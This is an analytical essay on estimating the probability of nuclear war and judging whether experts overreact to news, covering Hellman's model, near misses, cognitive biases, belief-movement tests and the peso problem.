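*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how Martin Hellman estimated the yearly rate of nuclear war arising from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He estimated from history that events capable of starting such a crisis occur at a rate of 6% a year and that a third of them turn into one. He could not estimate from history how often a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or how often that use becomes a full-scale war, so he gave each a probability of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the four numbers gives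 a yearly rate between 0.02% and 0.5%.

Suppose one of these initiating events happens. The chance that it leads to full-scale war is between 0.3% and 8%, about 17 times the ordinary yearly figure, because the forecaster no longer has to multiply by the 6% yearly chance of an initiating event. That increase should disappear if the crisis passes. The event also changes the estimated rate of initiating events. Hellman based that rate on three events, so a fourth would raise it by about a third. The same news can therefore justify a very large rise in a forecast for the coming year and a modest one for the coming century.

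After Russia invaded Ukraine, J. Peter Scoblic, the nuclear expert who reviewed Samotsvety's London estimate, put the pre-invasion chance of a nuclear war between America and Russia at 0.65% a year. Given the invasion, he estimated a 5% chance of conventional fighting between Russia and NATO within a year, and a 25% chance that such fighting would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives 1.25%, almost double the pre-invasion figure, so the implied likelihood ratio is about two.

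Doubling the estimated risk is a modest response to the largest invasion in Europe since 1945. But Scoblic's 5% was the midpoint of a range from zero to 10%. If he had chosen 2%, the product would have been 0.5%, and the invasion would have seemed to make nuclear war less likely. Breaking a forecast into steps shows where people disagree, but it does not make the individual estimates less uncertain.

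### How to read a near miss

A near miss is a failure that did not lead to catastrophe, so people can cite the same incident as evidence of danger or of working safeguards. Chatham House sees danger in the nuclear record, arguing that the world has been lucky and that individuals, often disobeying protocol, prevented disaster. Baum and colleagues note that specialists disagree sharply, some arguing that many incidents came close to nuclear war and others that none has since 1945.

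One false alarm that passes without war is weak evidence that safeguards work, but a long series of them is much stronger evidence. Suppose safeguards are either weak, so that a serious false alarm has a 10% chance of starting a war, or strong, so that the chance is 0.1%. The probability that one alarm passes without war is 90% with weak safeguards and 99.9% with strong ones, so one such alarm should raise the odds that safeguards are strong by only about 11%. The probability that twenty alarms all pass without war is 12% with weak safeguards and 98% with strong ones, so twenty such alarms should raise those odds eightfold.

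The fact that an alarm occurred is also evidence of weakness if weak systems produce serious alarms twice as often as strong ones. If an alarm ends harmlessly 90% of the time in a weak system and 99.9% of the time in a strong one, a single harmless alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2 × 0.9/0.999, or about 1.8, in favour of weakness. On these assumptions, a near miss should make a forecaster more worried, even though it caused no harm.

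It also matters which safeguard stopped the incident. A false alarm in the American system must pass through a series of conferences before reaching the president. If officers dismiss it at the first conference, the screening has worked as intended, but if it reaches the president before anyone notices the mistake, several safeguards have failed and only the last has held. An incident that ended safely because someone disobeyed orders is more worrying still, since the next officer may obey.

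Historians often cannot establish how close an incident came to catastrophe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, which are mildly reassuring, Arkhipov only helped to calm Savitsky and the submarine never came close to firing. Participants' impressions are also unreliable. The online essay *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* points out that they may see great danger where there was little, or miss a real one.

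Counting near misses without judging their severity barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues list 60 historical incidents over 72 years that might have led to nuclear war. If we treat them all as equally dangerous and again start from a prior of half an event, the estimated chance of war per incident is 0.5/61, or 0.8%. Multiplying by the number of incidents a year gives a yearly rate of 0.68%. Ignoring the incidents and counting only the 72 years without nuclear war gives 0.69%. A longer list would raise the estimated frequency of incidents but lower the estimated danger of each, and the two effects almost cancel out.

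A long record of survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so every surviving observer sees a record without such a war. Partly for this reason, Baum and colleagues argue that the true risk is probably higher than the historical frequency. The argument applies less to a limited nuclear war, which would have left many people to record it.

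Near misses may also change the risk by teaching people to avoid the next one. Samotsvety's forecasters lowered their starting estimate of nuclear risk partly because they thought governments had learned from close calls. Scoblic doubted this, noting that historians were still discovering basic facts about the Cuban missile crisis and that any lessons would have to have reached the two men who could order a launch, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin.

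### What the models can justify

These arguments show that a large change in experts' forecasts after one event does not prove bias, but they do not show that any actual revision was the right size. After Fukushima, different treatments of the same record supported anything from an 8% increase to a 44-fold one, so a forecaster who chooses the weights after the event can defend almost any number.

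A forecaster has a better defence if they chose the weights beforehand, or at least applied them consistently. Someone who cites a ten-year half-life to explain a jump from 3.5% to 10.4% should be willing to cut the new estimate by a third after ten quiet years. If they are unwilling, they were using the half-life as an excuse for the jump. They should also give recent good news the same extra weight, which is one reason to examine all of a forecaster's revisions, not only the alarming ones.

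The counting model also provides a rough benchmark for the surveys. Experts' mean ten-year forecast of nuclear use rose from 5% in Tetlock's 1997 survey to 29.2% in Lugar's, a more than sixfold increase in yearly risk, although no nuclear attack had taken place. In the simple model, an actual attack after eighty years without one would only have tripled the estimate. A defender of the higher forecast could reply that the attacks of September 11th revealed a new kind of enemy, which made the older record a poor guide. To justify the full rise in the ten-year forecasts, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of nearly eight, or less if differences between the two panels and their questions account for part of the gap.

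## How do recency and availability distort judgements of rare events?

Recency and availability can make people overestimate a rare danger just after a shock and underestimate it when nothing has happened for a long time. Experiments have identified several mechanisms behind these errors, each working under different conditions. We therefore can't tell whether forecasters' estimates are too high or too low just from knowing that forecasters are biased.

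### What comes easily to mind

People are good at judging how easily examples would come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave 28 people seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, these estimates correlated at 0.93 with how many members people actually named.

People can misjudge how common something is when they rely on how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, 152 people considered five consonants, including K, that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Of these people, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the letters, and the median estimate was two to one in favour of the first position. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

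Nobody can recall a nuclear war between great powers, so forecasters have to imagine one. Tversky and Kahneman found that how easily people can imagine something also biases their estimates. They asked people how many committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because each choice of two members leaves out a different group of eight. But small committees are easier to picture, and people's estimates generally fell as the committees grew. People underestimated the number of committees of every size except two. By analogy, a forecaster may overestimate the probability of a catastrophe with one simple storyline and underestimate the probability of one that could happen in many complicated ways.

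In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. People tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Even allowing for that pattern, their estimates were too high for dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and too low for less dramatic ones such as diabetes and asthma.

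Only the difference between people's estimates for dramatic and quiet causes of death is good evidence of availability. People who are unsure of the numbers tend to give estimates that are too close together, which is enough to lead them to overestimate rare causes. A high estimate for a very rare catastrophe may likewise come from uncertainty about small numbers rather than vivid memories.

### The order in which evidence arrives

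Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by 4 and then by 1/2 gives the same result as multiplying by 1/2 and then by 4. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed a model of how people revise beliefs in which the order can matter:

new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is how strongly a person thinks the evidence supports or undermines a claim, R is the reference point for judging the evidence, and w is the weight they give it. When people judge whether evidence counts for or against a claim, R is zero and s runs from −1 to 1. For supporting evidence, the weight is then proportional to the distance between the current belief and certainty, and for opposing evidence it is proportional to the current belief itself. The same opposing evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than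 a weak one.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of war and then receives two reports, an alarming one with s = 0.3 and a reassuring one with s = −0.3. For simplicity, set both constants of proportionality to 1. If the alarming report comes first, the estimate rises to 37% and then falls to 26%. If the reassuring report comes first, the estimate falls to 7% and then rises to 35%. The final estimate is nine percentage points higher when the alarming report comes last.

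This form of recency bias requires mixed evidence, because two alarming reports would have the same effect in either order. The model predicts recency bias when people revise their beliefs after each item in a short series. When they read a series of simple items and make one judgement at the end, it predicts that the first items will count more. A forecaster who updates after every headline may therefore be more prone to recency bias than one who reviews the year's evidence in a single sitting.

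### Base rates and representative outcomes

People sometimes neglect base rates because they judge probability by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, call this representativeness, where an event seems probable if it resembles the population it comes from or has the salient features of the process that produces it. They expected people who judge this way to largely ignore sample size, since a small sample can resemble the population as closely as a large one. Three alarming incidents may then seem as informative as a long record.

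Tversky and Kahneman calculated that, in the engineers and lawyers experiment, the odds people gave of someone being an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for the group with more engineers, but the odds barely differed between the two groups.

Neglecting the base rate is especially damaging in forecasts of rare events. A forecaster who gives their starting log odds (the logarithm of the odds) only 80% of the proper weight will raise a 1% estimate to about 2.5% after reading an uninformative report. The same neglect has no effect on a starting estimate of 50%, because its log odds are zero.

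Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2018) turned representativeness into a theory of forecasting in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*. In their theory, people give too much weight to outcomes that new data have made more likely than they were before. The forecaster starts with the correct new probability of each outcome, multiplies it by (new probability / old probability)^θ, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For an event that either happens or doesn't, this simplifies to

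judged odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + θ)

When θ is zero, the forecaster follows Bayes' rule. With a θ of 1, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 5% estimate to 46% instead of the correct 17%. In this theory, the exaggeration depends on how the present differs from the recent past, so it fades once the news is no longer new, and a forecast can fall without any reassuring evidence.

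In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) found overreaction of this kind, but it depended on the question they asked. Participants saw an imaginary firm's share-price growth for one month. Growth averaged 100 if the firm was good and zero if it was bad. Participants then estimated either the chance that the firm was good or its expected growth the next month. The two answers should have been the same number, because a firm with a 70% chance of being good has an expected growth of 70.

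Participants underreacted to the evidence in 61% of their judgements of whether the firm was good and overreacted in 24%. When they forecast its growth, they underreacted in 40% of their answers and overreacted in 54%. A fifth of the growth forecasts were exactly 100 after good news or zero after bad news, as if one month's news were conclusive. Another 12% repeated the latest figure. Showing participants their own answers about the firm's quality hardly reduced the gap between their judgements and their forecasts.

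Experts may therefore make opposite errors on two questions about the same danger. They could be slow to accept that relations between two countries have become hostile, yet too quick to predict what those countries will do next. But the experiment's questions were about average growth, so it is only indirect evidence about estimates of rare catastrophes.

### Weak signals and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people often know which way news should move a belief but not how far. Because they are unsure how strong the news is, they treat its strength as closer to average than it is, and so overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

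To test this, they told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck contained more diamonds and the other more spades. Participants saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and estimated the probability that each deck had been picked. The researchers varied the mix of suits to create 16 strengths of evidence. The weakest evidence should have moved a 50% estimate to 50.5%, and the strongest should have moved it to about 95%.

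People treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong as it was. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at the point where the card should have moved the estimate to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Most earlier experiments had used stronger evidence than this, which helps explain why psychologists had mainly found underreaction. When both decks had the same mix, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people weren't simply reluctant to leave an estimate unchanged.

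If S is the size of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the fitted curve for perceived strength is

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

On this curve, people treat a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16 and a ratio of 19 as only about 7.4. A ratio of 19 justifies raising a probability from 5% to 50%, but a typical participant would raise it only to about 28%. The diagnostic expectations model predicts that people would overreact to such strong evidence, because it assumes they exaggerate every likelihood ratio.

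Base-rate neglect doesn't explain the result. A second experiment varied the starting probability between one half, one third and one quarter, and the same pattern appeared. Participants neglected base rates slightly when the evidence was strong, but not when it was weak.

A third experiment used basketball instead of cards. Augenblick and colleagues told 500 fans the probability that a team would win from a given position, then asked them to revise it after a basket or a miss. Early in a game, a basket barely changes a team's chance of winning, and fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight. In the fourth quarter, when a basket can decide the game, they gave events less than two-thirds of their proper weight. The fitted curve implies that fans switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in this experiment, so there is no universal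 dividing line between weak and strong news.

Betting and financial markets behaved similarly. The researchers analysed more than five million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events, as well as prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Early in games, and months before options expired, the probabilities implied by prices moved more than the new information justified. Late in games, they moved too little in most sports. In the options market, the excess movement disappeared or reversed in the last two weeks before expiry.

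The market evidence shows that money and experience don't eliminate the pattern, but it is less conclusive than the experiments. The researchers couldn't observe how informative each piece of news was, so they used the time left before the outcome instead. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their expectations. The options analysis covered only the last 100 trading days before expiry, whereas forecasts of catastrophe often look decades ahead.

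### A steady flow of alarming news

Much of the news about catastrophic risks is weak evidence. A threatening speech or a failed round of talks may be only slightly more likely if war is coming than if it isn't. If people overreact to each report, the errors can accumulate.

Suppose an alarming report appears in 55% of months if a war is coming and in 50% if it isn't. A month with a report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a quiet month 0.9. After ten months of each, a forecaster who started with a 1% probability of war should now put it at about 0.9%. Someone who weighed the reports correctly but ignored the quiet months would put it at 2.6%. If they also overreacted to each report as people did in the card experiment, they would reach 4.2%, although the evidence as a whole was slightly reassuring.

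More of that error comes from ignoring the quiet months than from overreacting to the reports. If the forecaster exaggerated both kinds of news equally, the estimate would swing too much but wouldn't rise so far. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't apply when people ignore very weak information. Quiet months are easy to ignore because journalists rarely report that nothing happened.

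People may also seek out too much weak news. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2023) describe an extra part of the card experiment in which participants could pay to see cards. Most bought at least one card even when the evidence was too weak to justify the price, while 81% bought too few when the evidence was strong. Curiosity may explain some of the excess buying, but it doesn't explain why people bought too little of the strong evidence.

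Reading the news less often might reduce overreaction to a batch of weak reports, but it would make underreaction to strong ones worse. In an experiment, people gave less weight to three cards shown together than to a single card that supported the same conclusion. The finding is tentative, because participants always saw the single cards first and may have become more cautious with practice.

These findings don't justify forecasters dismissing news just because it is alarming. Evidence of an order to prepare nuclear weapons might be strong, and the experiments suggest that people underreact to strong evidence. The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. Some experts see a near miss as a warning and others see it as proof that safeguards work, and this confusion could lead people to underreact even if the evidence is weak.

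### Complacency in quiet periods

When people learn about a risk from their own experience, they often behave as if rare events were less likely than they are. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Participants chose between two gambles. Some read a description that listed every payoff and its probability, and others learned about the gambles by sampling outcomes before choosing. Those who read the description chose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, and those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little.

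People misjudge rare events partly because their own experience is a small sample. A homeowner who faces a 1% yearly risk of flooding has a 74% chance of seeing no flood in thirty years, and a 22% chance of seeing exactly one. If everyone judged the risk from their own record, about three-quarters would put it at zero and most of the rest would put it at 3.3% a year. The average estimate would be correct, but most people would underestimate the risk and a minority would overestimate it.

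Hertwig and colleagues examined a second cause, the extra weight people give to the latest outcomes they sample. A rare event is usually absent from those outcomes, so recency bias tends to lower people's estimates of its probability. The bias raises those estimates only when the event has happened recently.

In *Reliance on Small Samples, the Wavy Recency Effect, and Similarity-Based Learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) found that people making repeated choices can act soon after a rare event as if another had become less likely. Their caution increases later and then fades. The proposed explanation is that people look for patterns and compare the present with earlier moments that followed similar events. Those moments were usually safe because rare events seldom happen twice in a row.

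These laboratory choices took place in quick succession with frequent feedback, so we can't infer from them how many months a dip in concern might last after a real disaster. Unlike the participants, experts on catastrophic risk can draw on both descriptions and experience. A briefing may lead them to overweight a remote danger that they have learned to discount after decades without a catastrophe.

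### Insurance after a flood

Flood insurance provides a test outside the laboratory. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked insurance purchases in American communities before and after large regional floods. The number of insured households jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to its earlier level. It also rose, though by less, in unflooded communities that shared a television market with flooded ones.

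A forecaster who remembered the whole record and thought the risk was constant would raise their estimate after a flood and lower it only slowly. For a town with one flood in eighty years, the simple counting model gives a yearly risk of about 1.9%, which rises to 3.1% if a flood comes in year 81. After ten more quiet years it is still about 2.7%, so more than two-thirds of the increase remains. If insurance purchases follow beliefs about risk, they shouldn't return to their old level nearly so soon.

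A changing risk could justify a faster decline, but a ten-year half-life makes sense for an event this rare only if the risk changes by roughly 70% in a typical year. New buildings, levees and a changing climate alter flood risk, but rarely that fast, so rational discounting is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

Migration is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in insurance purchases after a flood. If 8% of a town's households moved away each year, only 43% of those who had lived through the flood would remain after ten years. Newcomers who hadn't heard about the flood could bring purchases down even if nobody who experienced it had forgotten. In this example, migration could explain more than half of the decline, but not a complete return to the level before the flood.

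Gallagher concluded that the pattern best fits a model in which people learn by Bayes' rule but forget past floods or have incomplete information about them. His model therefore allows for migration as well as forgetting. Tracking the same households after a flood would help separate the two, since newcomers could not cause a decline among people who stayed.

The response in places that shared only the television coverage also has two possible explanations. The coverage may have made floods easier to imagine, or it may have given residents useful evidence about a danger their own town faced too.

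## Can the pattern of revisions reveal overreaction?

The pattern of revisions can reveal overreaction when it is examined across many questions whose answers are now known. A single forecaster's estimate that rose in a crisis and then fell back doesn't prove overreaction, because rational forecasts sometimes do the same. This approach is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right forecast, which nobody knows for nuclear war. But it works badly for very rare events, because most of the information comes from the few cases in which the event happens.

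### Why a forecast should equal the average of its future values

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of war this year but expects, on average, to give 15% next month. She already has reason to think 10% is too low, so she should raise it now. A rational forecast therefore equals the expected value of any later forecast of the same event. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

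The rule constrains only the average revision. Suppose the forecaster is at 10% and is waiting for a report that has a one in four chance of being alarming, in which case she would go to 25%. A reassuring report must then take her to 5%, since a quarter of 25 plus three-quarters of 5 is 10. She has a three-in-four chance of lowering her forecast, but the possible rise is three times as large as the possible fall, so the average revision is zero.

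### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this rule into a test. They define belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Whatever the evidence, a rational forecaster's expected movement must equal the expected fall in her uncertainty, so large or frequent revisions should, on average, leave her more certain.

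Their simplest example has a person watching two tosses of a fair coin and forecasting the chance of two heads.

| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16. Initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16, and it always falls to zero by the end.

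The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision from p to q,

movement − fall in uncertainty = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

Once the forecaster has stated p, the first bracket is fixed, and for a rational forecaster the second averages zero. The formula also shows that excess movement means forecasts drift towards 50% on average, rising when they are below it and falling when they are above it.

Overreaction produces this drift because it exaggerates surprises more than confirmations. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster at 20% who receives a signal that is right 80% of the time would move to 50% if the signal is alarming and to about 6% if it is reassuring. If she counts the signal twice, she moves to 80% or 1.5% instead, so the error adds 30 points to the rise but only about four to the fall. Alarming signals arrive 32% of the time, so her forecast rises on average from 20% to almost 27%.

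Base-rate neglect also causes excess movement, so the sign of the test result can't distinguish it from overreaction. Underreaction and confirmation bias (giving too much weight to what one already believes) generally cause too little movement. In simulations with twenty signals, forecasters who gave each new signal 25% too much weight moved 27% too much, while those who gave their previous belief only three-quarters of its proper weight at each step moved 144% too much. Repeatedly discounting one's previous belief means discounting old evidence, so the test is especially sensitive to recency bias.

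Calibration can miss recency bias completely. A forecaster could start at 50%, receive twenty signals that are each right three times out of four, and remember only the latest. She says 75% after a positive signal and 25% after a negative one. Her 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time, so she is perfectly calibrated. But her forecast keeps switching between 75% and 25%, and by the time she learns the answer, her expected movement is about 2, eight times her initial uncertainty of 0.25.

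Frequent revision is not by itself a sign of overreaction. The essay *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing one's estimate of AI catastrophe by a percentage point in most weeks can be rational. Each one-point revision adds only 0.0001 to movement, while someone at 10% has an initial uncertainty of 0.09. If she moved only in one-point steps, she should expect to make 900 of them before reaching certainty, which would take about 17 years at one a week.

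The test requires forecasts stated as probabilities. A rational forecaster's estimate of a quantity, such as the expected number of deaths in a war, can move back and forth by large amounts if the range of possible values is wide enough. To test such estimates, a researcher would also have to ask how uncertain the forecaster was.

### What the test found

Augenblick and Rabin compared how much forecasts moved with how much uncertainty fell, using data from 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters came from professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and the organisers encouraged them to update often. After each question resolved, the researchers added a final forecast of 0% or 100% to match the outcome. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' uncertainty fell.

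That figure comes from the 2019 working paper. The journal version, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), again applies the same test to individuals, an algorithm and markets.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the excess was more than four standard errors from zero. Careless reporting could inflate movement, because random noise adds to the squared changes in a forecast without adding knowledge. But to produce the whole excess, the noise in a forecast near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Day-to-day variation that large would itself be a fault if it were in people's beliefs and not just in their reports.

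The tendency also looks like a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Still, 20% is an average, and only 64% of the forecasters moved too much. The organisers paid forecasters for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made the forecasters less careful. The result doesn't identify which revisions were too large, and neglecting base rates could have produced it as easily as exaggerating the importance of news.

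Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about 5% more over whole sporting events than the fall in uncertainty justified. They moved too much early on and too little later, and these errors partly cancelled out in the total. A forecaster whose total movement matches the fall in uncertainty may therefore still be making both mistakes. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved about 7% too little.

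The test is much weaker at detecting a bad starting estimate. In one simulation, forecasters updated correctly but began at 60% when they should have begun at 50%. With a hundred forecasts followed from start to finish, the test rejected their rationality only 6% of the time, hardly more often than it wrongly rejected rational forecasters. An expert could start with far too high an estimate of the risk of nuclear war, revise it sensibly and pass. An expert who overlooked a piece of evidence could also pass, because her forecasts would look like those of a rational person who never received it.

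### Why rare events need so many questions

An expert might give a 1% chance of nuclear war this year, raise it to 16% during a crisis and end the year at 0%. Her movement, the sum of her squared revisions, would be 0.15² + 0.16², or 0.0481. Her initial uncertainty would be 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, so her movement would be almost five times a rational forecaster's average.

A rational forecaster could easily have done this. Suppose that a crisis occurs in one year out of sixteen, that 16% of crises end in war, and that wars never start without one. The right forecast of war is then 1% at first, 16% if a crisis begins, and 0% once the danger of a crisis has passed.

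| What happens | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 93.75% | 0.0001 |
| Crisis, no war | 5.25% | 0.0481 |
| Crisis and war | 1% | 0.7281 |

The average movement is 0.0099, exactly as it should be. About one in nineteen rational forecasters would follow the suspicious path. Nearly three-quarters of the expected movement comes from the 1% of cases that end in war.

Augenblick and Rabin give a limit for judging a single path of forecasts without knowing the evidence behind it. A rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement reaching twenty times her initial uncertainty. If she starts at 1%, that threshold is 0.198. The expert's movement to 16% and back during an alarm falls well short of the threshold. She would have to go to about 32% and back to reach it.

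The American estimates of 2022 also fall short of the limit for their starting point, which is twenty times the initial uncertainty of 0.0475. If 5%, 10% and 50% had all been estimates of the same event's probability, and the event had then not happened, the movement would have been about 0.41, or nearly nine times that uncertainty. The 50% was conditional, so the three figures probably don't form a single series anyway.

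Choosing a path because it looks dramatic weakens the evidence further. Someone who searches the records of a hundred rational forecasters facing unrelated risks like the one in the table should expect to find about five such false alarms.

Combining many questions makes the test more powerful. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3, a rule of thumb they derived from simulations. For resolved questions, the initial uncertainties should add up to at least 3. That takes 12 questions with starting forecasts of 50%, about 33 at 10%, about 300 at 1% or about 3,000 at 0.1%.

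The 300 questions have to be reasonably independent. Three hundred experts answering one question don't meet this requirement, because they share the same news and outcome. Even 300 independent questions may be too few, because the rule worked poorly in some simulations where forecasts near 0% or 100% made large, lopsided movements, as catastrophe forecasts can. With 300 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is about a 5% chance that none will happen.

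### Comparing revisions with later errors

A second test asks whether forecasters who have just raised an estimate then turn out to be too high. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed it for economic forecasts. With a probability forecast, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the regression is

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

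For a rational forecaster, b should be zero, because a revision she already knows about shouldn't predict her error. A positive b means outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision than the new forecast, so she underreacted. A negative b indicates overreaction. If b is −0.5 and she raises her forecast by 20 points, a rise of 10 would have been right on average.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied the average forecast of a group, where b can be positive even if every forecaster is rational. In one of their models, a fraction λ of forecasters receives no new information in each period, and b equals λ/(1 − λ). If half the group is out of date, b is 1 and the average forecast moves only half as far as it should.

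A panel's average forecast can hide overreaction by its members. Suppose one expert in a panel of five sees a secret report that justifies raising a 5% risk of war to 17%, and she goes to 30%. The others stay at 5%, so the average rises to 10%. She has overreacted, but the average has moved less than the report justifies. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this argument to explain why professional economic forecasters mostly overreacted individually while their average forecasts underreacted. A survey that publishes only the panel's average or median therefore can't show whether its members overreact.

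Mistakes in recording a forecast can look like overreaction, because the new forecast is added when calculating the revision and subtracted when calculating the forecast error. If someone types 20% when she means 10%, her revision comes out ten points too high and her forecast error ten points too low.

### The peso problem

The regression has a more serious weakness when the catastrophe never occurs in the sample. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso market, where they first noticed it. Traders who rationally expect a large but uncertain change, such as a devaluation, will seem to make systematic errors as long as it hasn't happened.

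Suppose the rational forecasters from the crisis example answer 160 independent questions, ten of which involve a crisis. In those ten, the forecast rises by 15 points, to 16%. In the other 150, the forecast falls by one point, to zero, and the error is zero. The regression result then depends entirely on how many of the ten crises end in war.

| Wars after ten crises | Probability | Estimated b |
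|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | −1 |
| 1 | 33% | −0.38 |
| 2 | 29% | +0.25 |
| 3 or more | 21% | +0.88 or higher |

If no wars occur, every forecast of 16% is 16 points too high, and the regression implies that the forecasters should have ignored the crises. The points also lie exactly on a line, so the usual standard error is zero and the false result looks certain. One more war can make the same forecasts look like underreaction instead of overreaction.

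The movement test errs in the opposite direction on the same data. With ten false alarms and no wars, total movement is about 0.50 and the initial uncertainties add up to 1.58, so the forecasters seem to have moved too little. As long as forecasts stay below 50%, leaving out the catastrophes lowers measured movement relative to the fall in uncertainty. If none of the feared events has happened, excess movement across many independent questions is therefore better evidence of overreaction than a negative b.

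The peso problem becomes a weaker defense of a forecast as peaceful outcomes accumulate. If each crisis really carries a 16% chance of war, there is a 17% chance that ten in a row will pass peacefully, but only about one chance in 6,000 that fifty will. Nuclear crises that serious are so rare that forecasters can still use this defense. Forecasters who give similar odds to smaller, more frequent dangers, such as a regional outbreak or a border clash, will lose it sooner.

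Whether someone seems to overreact also depends on whether the benchmark includes the risk of extreme events. *Tail Risk and Expectations* (2022) models people who use Bayes' rule to learn from imperfect information about an economy with such a risk. They have no psychological bias in the model, but they overreact compared with people in a model without that risk. A critic whose benchmark omits catastrophic risk may therefore be faulting forecasters for taking it into account.

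The regression can also give misleading results when the world changes, because it assumes that b stays the same throughout the period. The newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) describes a study by Stillwagon that tested American economic forecasts for abrupt changes in the relationship b measures. The regression's conclusions reversed once it allowed for such changes. Wars and new weapons could plausibly cause similar changes in forecasts of catastrophe, and there would be much less data to detect them.

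### Forecasts with a deadline

Many forecasts are about whether something will happen by a given date. Economists call these fixed-event forecasts, because the target stays the same as the date gets closer. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study, uses data from fund managers who each month forecast inflation at the same future date.

When forecasters repeatedly revise a forecast of the same event, researchers can compare each revision with the one before it without waiting for the outcome. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, pointed out that successive revisions should be uncorrelated if people use all the information in their past forecasts. A tendency for rises to follow rises suggests slow adjustment, which is what 50 of his 51 tests of economic and energy forecasts indicated. If falls tend to follow rises, forecasters may be overreacting and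 later correcting themselves. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered pooling forecasts of several events to get a stronger test when there are few forecasts of each.

Pooling events won't remove the peso problem unless some of them happen. In a sample of crises that all ended peacefully, every rise in the forecast probability is eventually followed by a fall, even if the forecasters were right to worry.

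Deadlines create another pattern that people easily mistake for bias. If the danger is constant, a forecast should usually fall as its deadline approaches, as in the example of nuclear risk by 2045. A forecaster who starts with a 10% chance of war within a year should be down to 5.1% after six months without one. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, defends forecasters who keep lowering their estimates in this way.

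Her forecast can fall steadily like this even if she wasn't too alarmed at the start. In the first month there is a 0.87% chance that war breaks out and her forecast rises to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 9.2%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes still average 10%, so she can't subtract the likely fall in advance.

Lewis thinks that predictable drift is common even without a deadline effect. If someone gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election, she should expect the next piece of evidence to favour him. That evidence might raise her forecast to 63%, while a surprise would lower it to 54%. For these forecasts to average 60%, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall. Similarly, someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should expect most new evidence to make it look even less likely, with a small chance of evidence that makes it look much more likely.

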